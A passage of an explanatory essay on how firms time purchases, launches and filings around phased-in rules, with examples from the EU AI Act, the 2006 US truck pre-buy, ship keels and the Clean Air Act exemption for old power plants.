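# How firms exploit the timing of phased-in rules, and how AI rules can resist it

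## What is a phase-in schedule, and when does it pay to shift a date?

A phase-in schedule is the set of dates on which the parts of a new rule begin to apply to different firms or products. Emission limits, data-protection laws, tax reforms and the first broad laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have all started this way. Many schedules also exempt whatever existed before the rule, either for some years or permanently. A firm that sells, files or launches something a week before a cut-off may therefore owe far less than a rival that does the same thing a week after it, so some firms shift the date. Working out whether the shift is worthwhile for a firm is mostly arithmetic, but economists of law have long disagreed about whether legislators should give firms the opportunity at all.

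### Why rules start in stages

One reason is money already spent. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) imagines a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to comply with the rules at the time. Scrubbers now on the market are cleaner and cost less to buy and run, so a new factory should install one. The old factory would have to buy the new scrubber, remove the old one and perhaps rebuild around it. The public would gain only the extra reduction in smoke, because the old scrubber already catches some of it. If that extra reduction is worth less than the switch costs, society is better off if the factory keeps its old scrubber.

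Sometimes lawmakers shift a date because the state is not ready. The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI systems and models, entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting in steps until August 2027. By 2026 the technical standards that would show firms how to meet the duties for high-risk systems were behind schedule, and so were the national supervisory authorities. The legislators gave both delays as reasons in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the start of those duties to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards were available, with a maximum wait of six or twelve months from that decision. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, which give firms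 certainty but also let them plan to act just before the duties start.

Firms may need time to change their practices even when everyone else is ready. The same regulation gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking the output as AI-made. The legislators said they wanted to let providers adapt without disrupting the market.

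### The vocabulary

An invented law illustrates most of the terms. In January 2030 a parliament announces and adopts a rule that every factory boiler must carry a soot filter. New boilers need the filter from 1 January 2032, the *application date*, when the duty becomes legally binding. The inspectorate can investigate and fine only from 1 January 2033, the *enforcement date*. A boiler sold without a filter in mid-2032 is unlawful, but inspectors cannot act on it until 2033. The two years between the announcement and the application date are the *anticipation window*.

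The *trigger* is the event or measured quantity that makes a duty apply, in this case the sale of the boiler. Boilers sold before 2032 fall under a *legacy clause*, which exempts what existed before a cut-off date or gives it extra time. Lawyers also call this grandfathering. The exemption ends no later than the *backstop date*, 1 January 2037. It ends sooner if the owner makes a *significant change*, an alteration large enough to end a legacy exemption, such as doubling the boiler's output. Repainting the boiler would not count. A factory that needs a boiler in 2033 but buys it in December 2031 to escape the filter is *front-loading*, which means moving an event to before a cut-off date so that the old rule applies.

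In EU law, *placing on the market* means first making a product, AI system or model available on the Union market, as when a Korean firm first supplies a new toy to shops in Lyon. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines extend the phrase to models that customers reach through an API, a connection that lets their programs send requests to the provider's computers. The EU also regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A language model that translates, writes code and summarises contracts qualifies, but a model that only reads chest X-rays does not. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days. The EU uses 10²⁵ FLOP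 as the threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model belongs in its most strictly regulated class, though the presumption can be rebutted.

### Three ways to move a date

Front-loading is the best known of the moves, and the standard example is truck buyers purchasing before new emission limits take effect. There is broader evidence that people readily shift dates, much of it from tax. Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, reviewed research on American tax changes since the 1980s and put the timing of transactions at the top of a hierarchy of responses, above labour supply, saving and investment, which reacted much less. For example, when the tax rate changes, the temporary response in sales of shares at a profit is much larger than the permanent one, because investors change when they sell far more than how much they sell over the years.

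People and firms can also benefit from moving a date later. The American tax reform of 1986 cut the top marginal rate from 50% that year to 28% in 1988. A top-rate taxpayer who could delay a $100,000 bonus from 1986 to 1988 kept $72,000 of it instead of $50,000. Similarly, the owner of a boiler exempt under a legacy clause can keep the exemption longer by putting off a rebuild that would count as a significant change.

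A firm can also keep its business the same and change only the timing of a filing or measurement. Suppose a duty falls on companies with 50 or more staff on 31 December. A company with 52 lets three contracts lapse on 30 December and renews them on 2 January, so it has 49 staff on the day that counts and avoids the duty. Slemrod notes that American estate tax returns suggest even the timing of deaths responds slightly to changes in the tax, though some of this may be a change only in the *reported* date of death.

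Most of this evidence concerns individuals and taxes, where moving a date may take no more than a phone call. Finishing a factory a year early is far more expensive. The tax findings therefore show that people will move dates when it is easy, but they offer little evidence of how many firms will do so when it is expensive.

### Preparation, avoision and breach

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for conduct that complies with the letter of a law, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm, for instance by saving compliance costs. One of the paper's examples comes from the EU's regulation of genetically modified crops. Some seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as "genetically modified".

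Their taxonomy of moves against the AI Act covers the law's scope, exemptions and categories. It has no heading for timing, but a shifted date can pass all three tests. They caution that firms were still working out their response to the Act and that few cases had been documented. It would therefore be a mistake to cite their list of possible moves as a record of what firms have done.

The boiler law illustrates the differences between preparation, avoision and breach. A factory that trains its staff and orders filters in 2031 is preparing. So is a factory whose old boiler fails that December and which immediately buys a replacement, because it gains an exemption without having shifted the date of its purchase. A factory that doesn't need a boiler until 2033 but buys one in December 2031 and stores it is practising avoision. A factory that buys in February 2032 and has the seller backdate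 the invoice to December is in breach. A factory whose filter arrives three months late is also in breach, even though it hasn't gamed the rule.

An outsider can't distinguish the purchase that replaced a failed boiler from the one stored under the tarpaulin, because both are recorded simply as purchases in December 2031. In the sales totals, a spike just before the cut-off and a drop just after it suggest that some buyers moved their dates, though not which ones. The test of intent can also be hard to apply. If parliament allowed two years partly so that makers could clear their stock of old boilers, it invited some of those December sales, and it would be hard to argue that they defeat the law's purpose.

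### The firm's sum

A firm gains from shifting a date if the present value of the compliance cost it avoids during the exemption exceeds the cost of moving the event plus the expected penalty:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C}{(1+r)^t} > M + pF$$

Here *C* is the yearly cost of compliance, *T* the length of the exemption in years, *r* the discount rate, *M* the cost of moving the event, *p* the probability of a penalty and *F* its size. Future costs are discounted because a euro due in five years matters less to a firm than a euro due now.

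Suppose complying with a rule costs a firm 2 million euros per product at the end of each year, and the discount rate is 5%. In present value, a five-year exemption for one product saves 1.90 million in the first year, 1.81 million in the second and so on down to 1.57 million in the fifth, or about 8.7 million in total. Launching early to qualify costs 3 million, in overtime and in selling a less finished product. The early launch is lawful, so the expected penalty is zero and the firm gains 5.7 million. If a backstop ended the exemption after one year, the firm would save only 1.9 million and lose money by launching early.

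| Length of exemption | Present value (million euros) | Gain after a moving cost of 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 years | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 years | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 years | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| No end | 40.0 | 37.0 |

The last row is an upper bound, since no product stays in use forever. Still, the firm's incentive to launch early depends mostly on the length of the exemption, and much less on fines. The chance of a regulator treating the early launch as a sham and imposing a fine of 15 million would have to reach about 38% before the firm lost interest. Fines do not deter an early launch that is plainly lawful.

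The saving also depends on whether the cost recurs. If compliance is a single payment of 2 million and the exemption puts it off for five years, the firm saves only the interest, about 0.43 million, so it would lose money by spending 3 million to launch early. The example's yearly 2 million may also be high for a single AI product. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to 400,000 euros for bringing some systems and models into compliance with the AI Act. Putting off a one-time bill of that size for five years saves about 87,000 euros. If the firm expects to retire the system before the exemption ends, the saving is the whole bill.

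The same inequality applies to delay and re-timing, with different numbers. For the company that lets three contracts lapse over New Year, the exemption lasts only until the next count, but the move costs almost nothing and the company can repeat it every December. For the owner of an exempt plant, the cost is the profit lost by not modernising. In Shavell's formal model of this case, if the state ends an exemption once spending on modifications passes a set limit, some owners who would have spent more stop exactly at the limit, forming a cluster there. One drawback of such a clause is therefore that it deters some investment.

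### Should a new rule spare what already exists?

Legislators might avoid these problems by refusing exemptions. Kaplow (1986) gave the best-known argument for something close to that in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*. He argued that a change in government policy is in many respects a risk like any other. The market normally balances softening risks against preserving incentives, and it seems better placed than the government to do so here too. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits the article with overturning the conventional wisdom of its day.

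Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, restates the case with an analogy to floods. People who expect the government to cover their flood losses build too much on flood plains, because they keep the gains but don't bear the losses. Expecting relief from legal change distorts investment in the same way. In an invented example, a plant costs 10 million euros to build and makes a chemical that may turn out to be harmful. There is a 70% chance that the chemical is harmless, in which case the plant earns 12 million. If it is harmful, the state bans it and the plant earns 4 million before the ban. Expected earnings are 9.6 million, so the firm rightly decides not to build. But if the firm could count on an exemption for existing plants, it would earn 12 million either way, so it would build the plant and keep selling the chemical even if it proved harmful.

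Kaplow also compares forms of relief. For a ban on a hazardous product, he ranks cash compensation above a legacy clause of equal value, because compensated producers at least stop producing. He ranks delay below the legacy clause, because delay spares new investment as well as old. A delay followed by an exemption for everything in place when the delay ends may let the most investment avoid the rule, because investors speed up to qualify. The boiler law has this structure, and the AI Act's clauses for systems already on the market are broadly similar. If the new rule keeps competitors out, an exemption can even leave existing producers better off than if the law had never changed, and the inequality above then understates the reward for entering early.

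Kaplow's conclusion assumes that the reform is good. If legislators ban a harmless product, the fear of the ban has discouraged something useful. Kaplow says that readers have taken some statements in the 1986 article too strongly, and blames this partly on his own exuberance.

Shavell replies that the argument leaves out what compliance has already achieved. In his main example, a firm has bought a safety device that holds the risk of an accident at 7%, and the harm from an accident turns out to be 700,000 dollars. A newer precaution would cost 20,000 dollars and cut the risk to 5%. Keeping the old device leaves an expected harm of 49,000 dollars. Switching costs 20,000 dollars and leaves an expected harm of 35,000, for a total of 55,000, so the firm should keep its device, even though a newcomer should buy the newer precaution. If the harm is instead 900,000 dollars, and the best new precaution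 costs 22,000 dollars and cuts the risk to 4%, the firm should switch, because the total is 58,000 dollars for switching and 63,000 for keeping the device.

The result depends on details that are useful for drafting rules. In the first case, if the old device also needs 9,000 dollars of upkeep, switching becomes the better choice. Upkeep tends to grow as equipment ages while newer technology improves, so Shavell doubts that exemptions should be indefinite, like the one for old American power plants. In the second case, a cost of 8,000 dollars for removing the old device would justify an exemption, but if the firm is renovating anyway and removal costs only 1,000, the exemption should end. This is the economic case for a significant-change clause. The reasoning doesn't apply to precautions that leave nothing durable behind. How often a firm inspects its tanks for leaks this year doesn't affect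 what inspections will cost next year, so a new rule on inspections should bind everyone at once.

In fields with no earlier rules, the argument for an exemption based on past compliance does not apply. If a factory never had a scrubber, fitting one brings the full benefit. Shavell finds that an exemption can then rest only on the extra expense of refitting a factory that wasn't designed for a scrubber. Many AI systems that predate AI laws are in that position.

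Kaplow and Shavell disagree about what firms are free to choose. Shavell accepts Kaplow's reasoning where the law makes a firm pay for whatever harm it causes, as under strict liability or a pollution tax, because the firm then chooses its own precautions and would be careless if it expected relief. Under a regulatory standard, he argues, the state has already prescribed the scrubber, so the prospect of a later exemption cannot distort the choice of scrubber. That seems right, but he concedes that regulation leaves some behaviour free and that exemptions may draw more firms into an activity. Firms are still free to choose the date of a purchase or launch. A firm that buys a boiler in December 2031 to beat the filter rule had spent nothing when parliament announced the rule, so it had no past investment to protect, and Shavell's case for sparing it is weak.

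In 1996 *Tax Transitions Opportunistic Retroactivity* could still describe opposition to such relief as the dominant view among legal academics.

The article itself called the argument elegant and compelling. Masur and Nash (2010) write in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* that scholars had by then accepted that relief is sometimes appropriate, but had neglected the question of which institution should decide on it. In separate work, Nash argues that people who see an exemption coming may behave inefficiently to secure more of it. A government will then look for ways to weaken that incentive, and people will start to anticipate those too. Exempting only the boilers in place on the day of the announcement would stop the rush in December 2031, but it would also give every factory that follows parliamentary drafts a reason to buy before the announcement.

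## Did firms buy trucks and start ships early to escape emission rules?

The best-studied case of front-loading is the purchase of heavy trucks in the United States before the emission standards of 2007. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised those standards in 2001, so truck buyers had years of warning. The standards covered only new engines, so a haulage company could keep running the trucks it owned and avoid the new technology by buying its next truck a little sooner. The industry calls such an early purchase a pre-buy. A study commissioned by environmental groups found no firm basis for saying that a large pre-buy happened in 2006, though most people in American trucking assume one did.

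The limit on particulate matter, mostly soot, fell from 0.1 to 0.01 grams per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of engine work. The limit on nitrogen oxides fell from 2.4 to 0.2. EPA expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to a truck's price at first and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Truck makers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000, and some analysts openly advised fleets to buy early.

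### Why a fleet would buy early

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, model a competitive freight market in which companies keep adding trucks until the last one only just pays for itself:

$$\int_0^T \big(P(t)-c(t)\big)\,e^{-rt}\,dt = K$$

Here *P* is the freight rate a truck earns at time *t*, *c* is its running cost, *r* is the discount rate, *T* is the truck's working life and *K* is its price. Running costs rise as the truck ages, and the owner retires it when they reach the freight rate.

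If a new standard adds 10,000 dollars to the price of a truck, the truck must earn about 950 dollars more each year to justify its purchase, assuming a discount rate of 5% and a working life of 15 years. Companies stop buying until freight rates have risen enough to cover this, which happens gradually as they retire old trucks without replacing them. The higher rates also make it worthwhile to keep old trucks running longer. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it for cars in 1982.

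A truck bought the week before the standard starts will also earn the higher freight rate, but its owner avoids paying the extra 10,000 dollars. Companies that anticipate this buy additional trucks until the glut lowers freight rates enough to cancel the later gain. The model therefore predicts a spike in sales just before the standard and an equal slump just after it, on top of any fall caused by the higher price. The glut also pushes the oldest trucks off the road early. In the shifting inequality, the cost of moving the purchase is the value of the use left in the replaced truck, or the expense of parking the new truck until there is work for it.

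### What the monthly sales show

To test the prediction, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins bought monthly data on American sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class, from 1991 to 2015. Sales averaged 14,367 a month. Their regression estimates each month's sales from national output and the real oil price, adjusting separately for each calendar year and each month of the year. They then compared actual sales with the regression's estimates around July 2007, which they treated as the start of the standard.

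In the seven months before that date, sales exceeded the prediction by about 4,450 trucks a month, or roughly 31,000 in total. In the seven months after it, they fell short by about 5,230 a month, or roughly 37,000 in total. The gap between the two totals is small enough that it could be chance, so the results look like a clear confirmation of the model.

This before-and-after comparison is less clear-cut than it looks, mainly because the standard may have begun earlier than the comparison assumes. *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022) follows a study prepared for EPA in placing the start in January 2007. The trade press of the time supports that date. In March 2007, *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported that many buyers had moved their replacements from 2007 into 2006, and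 that manufacturers already expected a bad year. If the standard began in January, six of the seven months in the "before" window came after it had started.

Sales in those six months weren't high either. Freeman and colleagues put them at 87,300 Class 8 trucks, or 14,550 a month, which is almost exactly the long-run average. They count as a spike only relative to the regression's baseline for 2007, which rests on little data. Every month of that year except July falls inside one of the two windows, leaving almost no evidence of what sales in an ordinary month of 2007 would have been. Meanwhile, the regression's allowance for 2006 absorbs most of that year's boom.

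The effect of this is visible when Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins change the length of the windows. With five months on each side, the spike is about 2,250 trucks a month and the slump 9,500. With six months, the spike is about 7,400 and the slump 4,000. They suspect that the oil price, which rose 66% in 2007, distorted these two versions. But the gap between the "before" and "after" windows stays between 9,000 and 11,800 trucks a month in every version. The regression is therefore good evidence that sales fell sharply during 2007, but rather poor evidence of how many trucks fleets bought early.

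### The study that rejected the pre-buy

Freeman and colleagues, at the consultancy ERM, wrote their study for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists while EPA was preparing its next truck standard. They were mainly concerned with jobs. Critics of the standard had argued that a pre-buy would lead factories to hire workers and then lay them off.

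Freeman and colleagues compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks, which the 2007 standard did not cover. If sales of both groups rise together, the cause is probably the economy, and only the difference between the groups can be an effect of the standard. In the six months before January 2007, sales of heavy vehicles were 38% higher than this comparison implied, and production was 65% higher. In the six months afterwards, neither differed measurably from the comparison, and employment didn't change measurably in either period. Because a vehicle bought early is one fewer bought later, they required both a spike and a slump as evidence of early buying. Finding no slump, they concluded that something other than the standard had caused the boom of 2006.

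The finding on employment seems solid. The finding on sales depends on pooling long-haul trucks with school buses, refuse lorries and delivery trucks. For Class 8 trucks alone, the paper's own results show sales 45% above expectation in the year before January 2007 and 23% below it in the year after. Both figures are statistically significant at the 99% level, and the pattern matches the paper's description of what a pre-buy would look like.

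They give two reasons for discounting it. The slump came in the second half of 2007, although one would expect it immediately after the deadline. Sales of heavy trucks also tend to fall before recessions, as they did before the one that began around the start of 2008. In *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Cooke (2022) adds an explanation for the boom: fleets were replacing unusually old trucks, which they had because of a credit crunch early in the decade.

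Smith and Lockridge reported that dealers had stocked up on trucks with 2006 technology, which could explain the delay. The sales figures count a truck when it is delivered to the customer, so trucks that spent the winter on dealers' lots would count as sales in early 2007 and would have kept sales high until the stock ran out.

The approaching recession surely explains part of the slump, but that weakens the comparison with cars, which is meant to show what truck sales would have been without the standard. Freeman and colleagues themselves point out that individuals buy most cars and light trucks, and that one would not expect those sales to drop ahead of a recession as truck sales do. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered the same comparison and rejected it because oil prices and the economy are unlikely to affect the two markets in the same way. They also rejected comparisons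 with Canadian trucks, which came under the same standard at the same time, and Mexican trucks, which came under it a model year later.

About two years before the recession started, forecasters were already expecting a slump because of the pre-buy. Work Truck's *New Emissions Rules Promise Disruption in Truck Sales*, from about the beginning of 2006, reported record monthly orders of 43,100 Class 8 trucks in North America, which experts thought the pre-buy had inflated. It quoted a projection by Kenny Vieth of ACT Research, a truck-market forecasting firm, that factories would build 358,000 heavy trucks in 2006 and 207,000 in 2007.

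### The reply from ACT Research

In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022), Vieth called the ERM study nonsense. He first argued that sales figures plainly show a spike before several deadlines. That doesn't settle much, since both sides agree that 2006 was a boom year but disagree about the cause.

Vieth's better argument is that fleets need both a motive and the means to buy early. He is answering Freeman and colleagues, who doubt the 2006 pre-buy partly because nobody finds one before the standards of 2010 and 2014. In 2014 fleets had no motive, because the new trucks burned less fuel. A truck driven 100,000 miles a year saves nearly 3,000 gallons a year if it gets 7.5 miles per gallon instead of 6.2, which soon repays a price increase of 6,000 dollars. Before 2010 fleets had a motive, but the country was in a deep recession and they could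 neither borrow nor find enough freight. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, who also found no strong effect around 1998, 2002 or 2010, suggest that 2006 differed because the 2007 technology was unfamiliar and buyers may have trusted the old engines more.

Most engine makers had agreed in a court settlement to meet the 2004 emission standards early, from October 2002. Studies disagree about whether truck production rose before that deadline. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that American and Canadian production of heavy trucks rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before it. Freeman and colleagues found that production and sales were significantly lower than expected in the same six months. Evidently, the choice of comparison can determine whether a study finds a rise or a fall.

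Estimates for 2007 differ just as widely. Freeman and colleagues collected several rival estimates, including those from the consultancy NERA and a team working for EPA. All the figures below are for Class 8 trucks except ACT's, which also includes Classes 6 and 7.

| Estimate | Start date used | Bought early | Missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | July 2007 | 31,000 in 7 months | 37,000 in 7 months |
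| Analysts cited by Smith and Lockridge | Not stated | 55,000 | Not stated |
| NERA, 2008 | January 2007 | 119,000 in 24 months | 183,000 in 24 months |
| Study for EPA, 2021 | January 2007 | None found | 15,400 in 6 months |
| ACT Research, 2022 | April 2007 | 147,000 in 21 months | Assumed equal |

NERA's figures are too high because it measured sales against a line that grows by 2% a year from 1995, and so counted the whole economic boom as pre-buying and the onset of the recession as its aftermath. The NERA and ACT studies gave the largest estimates, and Cooke notes that industry paid for both. But Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, who both worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group, also found a pre-buy, so industry funding does not fully explain the findings.

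Comparing trucks with their own past is sounder than comparing them with cars, but January is a better starting date than July. The most persuasive statistical evidence for a pre-buy is probably the Class 8 result from the study that concluded there was none, combined with what buyers, dealers and forecasters were saying at the time. Fleets very likely bought tens of thousands of trucks early, but nobody has separated the pre-buy from the business cycle well enough to justify a more exact number. The analysts' figure of 55,000 would be nearly a third of an average year's American sales.

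### Did early buying make the air dirtier?

A truck bought in 2006 polluted more than an equivalent one bought in 2007, but the pre-buy also led owners to retire some much older trucks. In the model, the pre-buy can raise or lower total emissions, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins did not estimate the net effect.

Buying a truck early added less nitrogen oxide pollution than the change in limits would suggest. Freeman and colleagues explain that the new limit of 0.2 grams was phased in between 2007 and 2010, and that most manufacturers used the averaging rules to sell engines emitting about 1.2 grams in the meantime. The old limit was 2.4 grams, so a truck bought early emitted about twice as much as the one its buyer would otherwise have bought later, rather than twelve times as much. For soot, the full tenfold reduction applied from the start.

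*A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025), from the research institute Resources for the Future, checked EPA's forecasts by rebuilding the agency's emissions model and replacing its assumptions about sales, scrappage and mileage with what had actually happened by 2022. EPA had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. The agency's largest error was assuming that owners would scrap old trucks sooner than they did, and it also underestimated how far they would drive them. The paper attributes almost none of the discrepancy to the pre-buy, which had a minimal effect on emissions in 2022.

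By 2022 a truck bought in 2006 was sixteen years old, and many must have been off the road. We can therefore learn little from the result about the air in 2008 or 2010, when those trucks were driven most, and it doesn't cover soot. It suggests that the long life of exempt trucks matters much more in the end than a rush of purchases before the deadline. Old power plants, which the law exempted until their owners modified them, raise the same problem on a larger scale.

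### The 2027 standard

In January 2023, the EPA published a stricter nitrogen oxide standard for engines from model year 2027. ACT Research expected it to cause the largest pre-buy ever, starting in 2025 or 2026, and Vieth predicted that prices would rise by $20,000 to $25,000 per truck.

The rule itself then became uncertain when EPA proposed in July 2026 to amend it. Guillén and Anchondo (2026) report in *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule* that the proposal keeps the numerical limits. But it shortens the period for which manufacturers must guarantee the emission controls, and it adds nonconformance penalties, which let a manufacturer pay to sell engines that miss the limit. EPA's draft analysis, *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later* (2026), estimates that the changes would add about 30,600 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2030 and 39,800 in 2040.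 A coalition opposing the changes argues in NRDC's *Coalition Comments on EPA's Proposed Repeal of Heavy Duty Truck Pollution Standards* (2026) that they would deeply undermine the 2023 standards. At the beginning of December 2026, fleets were still waiting for the final rule.

Fleets rushed to buy trucks in the first part of the year. By early September, Fisher (2026) reported in *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* that manufacturers had no production slots left for 2026, so factory capacity limited the pre-buy before the deadline arrived.

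Uncertainty then slowed orders. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders* (2026), freight rates were improving and many fleets may have been ready to buy, but they could not find out what a 2027 truck would cost. Guthrie (2026), in *ACT*, reports that October orders were 44% lower than a year earlier. In November, orders jumped to 57,100, which ACT calls an all-time monthly record.

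The slots for 2026 had sold out by September, so most of the November orders were presumably for trucks built in 2027. That record therefore does not look like a last-minute pre-buy. Lockridge (2026), in *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November*, attributes the orders to fleets that had given up waiting for EPA and ordered trucks they badly needed. Orders averaged about 35,400 a month over October and November, which ACT considers a more normal level of demand. The episode shows how much front-loading depends on a credible date. Fleets hurried while they expected costly trucks in January, and many stopped ordering once they no longer knew what would change then.

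### Keels and glider kits

Buying a truck early means paying for the whole truck early, but some rules apply based on an event that costs firms much less to move. Ships take years to build, so a standard for new ships has to define when a ship counts as new. International limits on nitrogen oxides from ships' engines use the laying of the keel, at the start of the hull's construction.

Suppose a stricter limit applies to keels laid from 1 January 2030, and a shipping company wants a vessel in 2033. If the yard lays the keel in December 2029, the vessel falls under the old limit, even though most of the work and most of the bills come later. Moving one early step by a few months gives the company an exemption that may last for the ship's whole life, so by the shifting inequality it has an unusually strong incentive to do so. This reasoning from how the trigger works can't show how many owners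 have used it. Only counts of keels laid in the months before and after a real cut-off could show that, and they would have to be checked for the effects of the business cycle, as with truck sales.

Firms can also avoid the deadline with a glider kit, a new truck body sold without an engine, into which the assembler puts an older one. If the law sets the emission limit by the age of the engine, the finished truck only has to meet the older engine's limit, even though almost everything else on it is new. A fleet that didn't buy trucks before the deadline can still use this route for as long as there are old engines to rebuild. To close it, a regulator would have to tie the limit to the age of the vehicle as well as the engine, or restrict how many such trucks an assembler may build.

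### How regulators have answered

American and European regulators have both written rules against building up stocks for sale after a deadline. Part 1068 of Title 40 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the EPA's general compliance rules for engines, lets manufacturers use up their normal inventory of older engines but forbids them to stockpile more. A manufacturer that usually holds 400 engines could keep installing those after the deadline, but it would break the rule if it let the stock grow to 4,000 in the autumn before. Normal inventory is hard to judge, because a company whose sales are growing has an innocent reason to hold more engines than last year.

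The European Union's approval rules limit how many end-of-series vehicles a manufacturer can sell. These are vehicles built under an approval that a new standard has since ended. An authority can enforce the limit by counting vehicles, without investigating why the manufacturer still has them. But the rule lets every manufacturer sell some of these vehicles, including one that deliberately overproduced.

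Neither approach would have stopped the pre-buy of 2006. Both restrict what manufacturers hold back to sell later, but a fleet can still legally order a finished truck before the deadline and drive it away. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend removing the reason to buy early, either by phasing in a standard so that the price never jumps or by giving credits to those who comply early. The 2007 standard partly did this by phasing in the nitrogen oxide limit over three years. But the soot limit applied in full from the first model year, and manufacturers had to add advanced exhaust filters to meet it.

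## What happened when old power plants were exempt until modified?

The owner of a coal-fired power plant can keep it running for half a century or more by replacing worn parts one at a time. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, in 1970, it set strict national standards for new plants but exempted existing ones. The exemption had no expiry date, and an old plant lost it only if the owner carried out a "modification". In 2006, companies and regulators were still arguing before the Supreme Court about what that word meant.

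### Strict limits for new plants

The 1970 amendments instructed EPA to write New Source Performance Standards, which require a plant to use the best technology for limiting its pollution. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires a company to get a permit before it builds or modifies a large plant. The permit has its own requirements for pollution controls. The 1977 amendments also effectively forced new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas. Existing plants still fell under the states' plans for meeting national air-quality goals.

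Hsu (2006) describes the reasons for exempting existing plants. A sudden change would frustrate their owners' expectations and discourage investment, and controls cost less when a company builds them in from the start. The exemption also helped politically, because it gave owners less reason to oppose the law. Supporters expected the old plants to close eventually and cleaner ones to replace them.

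The law defines a modification as any physical change to a plant, or any change in how it operates, that increases the amount of a pollutant it emits. Read literally, this would cover a new pipe that lets a leaky boiler run harder. EPA therefore wrote exceptions into its regulations, including one for "routine" maintenance, repair and replacement and one for longer operating hours. This gave companies that wanted to rebuild old plants without adding controls an incentive to call the work routine.

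### What an old plant was worth

An estimate prepared for EPA put the cost of meeting the standards at a new coal plant in a clean-air area at 0.73 to 0.98 cents per kilowatt-hour, most of it for the scrubber. For a 500-megawatt plant running at 70% of capacity, that would come to $22 million to $30 million a year.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, cite that estimate and explain why even utilities with regulated prices would want to avoid the expense. Regulators revised prices only from time to time. Between revisions, a utility's revenue stayed roughly constant, so it kept more of that revenue by running an old plant without a scrubber than by building a new plant with one. If regulators had fully adjusted prices to costs, the utility would have had no reason to prefer the old plant.

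A thorough overhaul would keep an aging plant running for decades but might end its exemption. The owner could present the work as routine, or put off repairs and accept a less efficient plant. The modification rule was supposed to stop owners from prolonging a plant's life artificially, but it could also discourage repairs that saved fuel.

### The steam drums at Port Washington

The first major court case about a power plant concerned Port Washington, on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee. The Wisconsin Electric Power Company had started up the plant's five coal units between 1935 and 1950. By the 1980s the air heaters had deteriorated badly, and several steam drums, the large vessels that separate steam from water, had cracks. The company had shut down one unit completely for fear that its drum would burst.

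The company planned to replace the drums, each 60 feet long, along with air heaters and other major parts. Each unit would be out of service for nine months, and the work would cost at least $70.5 million. The company had expected to retire two units in 1992 and the other three in 1999, but the renovation would allow the whole plant to run until 2010.

EPA decided that this was a modification, and the company sued. It argued that replacing a part with a similar one doesn't modify a plant, but only lets it work as it did before. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly* (1990) because Congress had written "any physical change". The judges wrote that the company's reading "would open vistas of indefinite immunity" from the rules.

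The company also argued that the work was routine. EPA judged this case by case, weighing the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work, and the court accepted its method. It counted heavily against the company that it had written in its own application that the project left out repetitive maintenance, and that a unit would normally need such work only once or twice in its life. The company pointed to forty air heaters that other plants had replaced without losing their exemptions, but EPA replied that those were of different types, at least one of which didn't require removing the whole heater.

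To count as a modification, the work also had to increase emissions, which the two programmes measured differently. The performance standards use the hourly rate. EPA compared what each unit could emit per hour just before the renovation and after it, and found an increase at three of the five units. The court upheld this. A major repair is more likely to count as an increase when the comparison starts from the plant's worn-out condition, so an owner who repairs early and in small steps has an advantage over one who waits.

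New Source Review counts emissions in tons per year, which depend on how much the plant will run. EPA had assumed that the renovated plant would run day and night all year, which it had never done. The court set that calculation aside but said that EPA did not have to rely on the company's unenforceable forecast. In its letter after the ruling, EPA recalculated the emissions using the plant's operating history.

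| Period or assumption | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|
| 1978–1979 | About 40% |
| 1983–1984, the baseline | 27% to 29% |
| 1988–1989 | Under 10% |
| After renovation, EPA's first calculation | 100% |
| After renovation, EPA's recalculation | About 42% |

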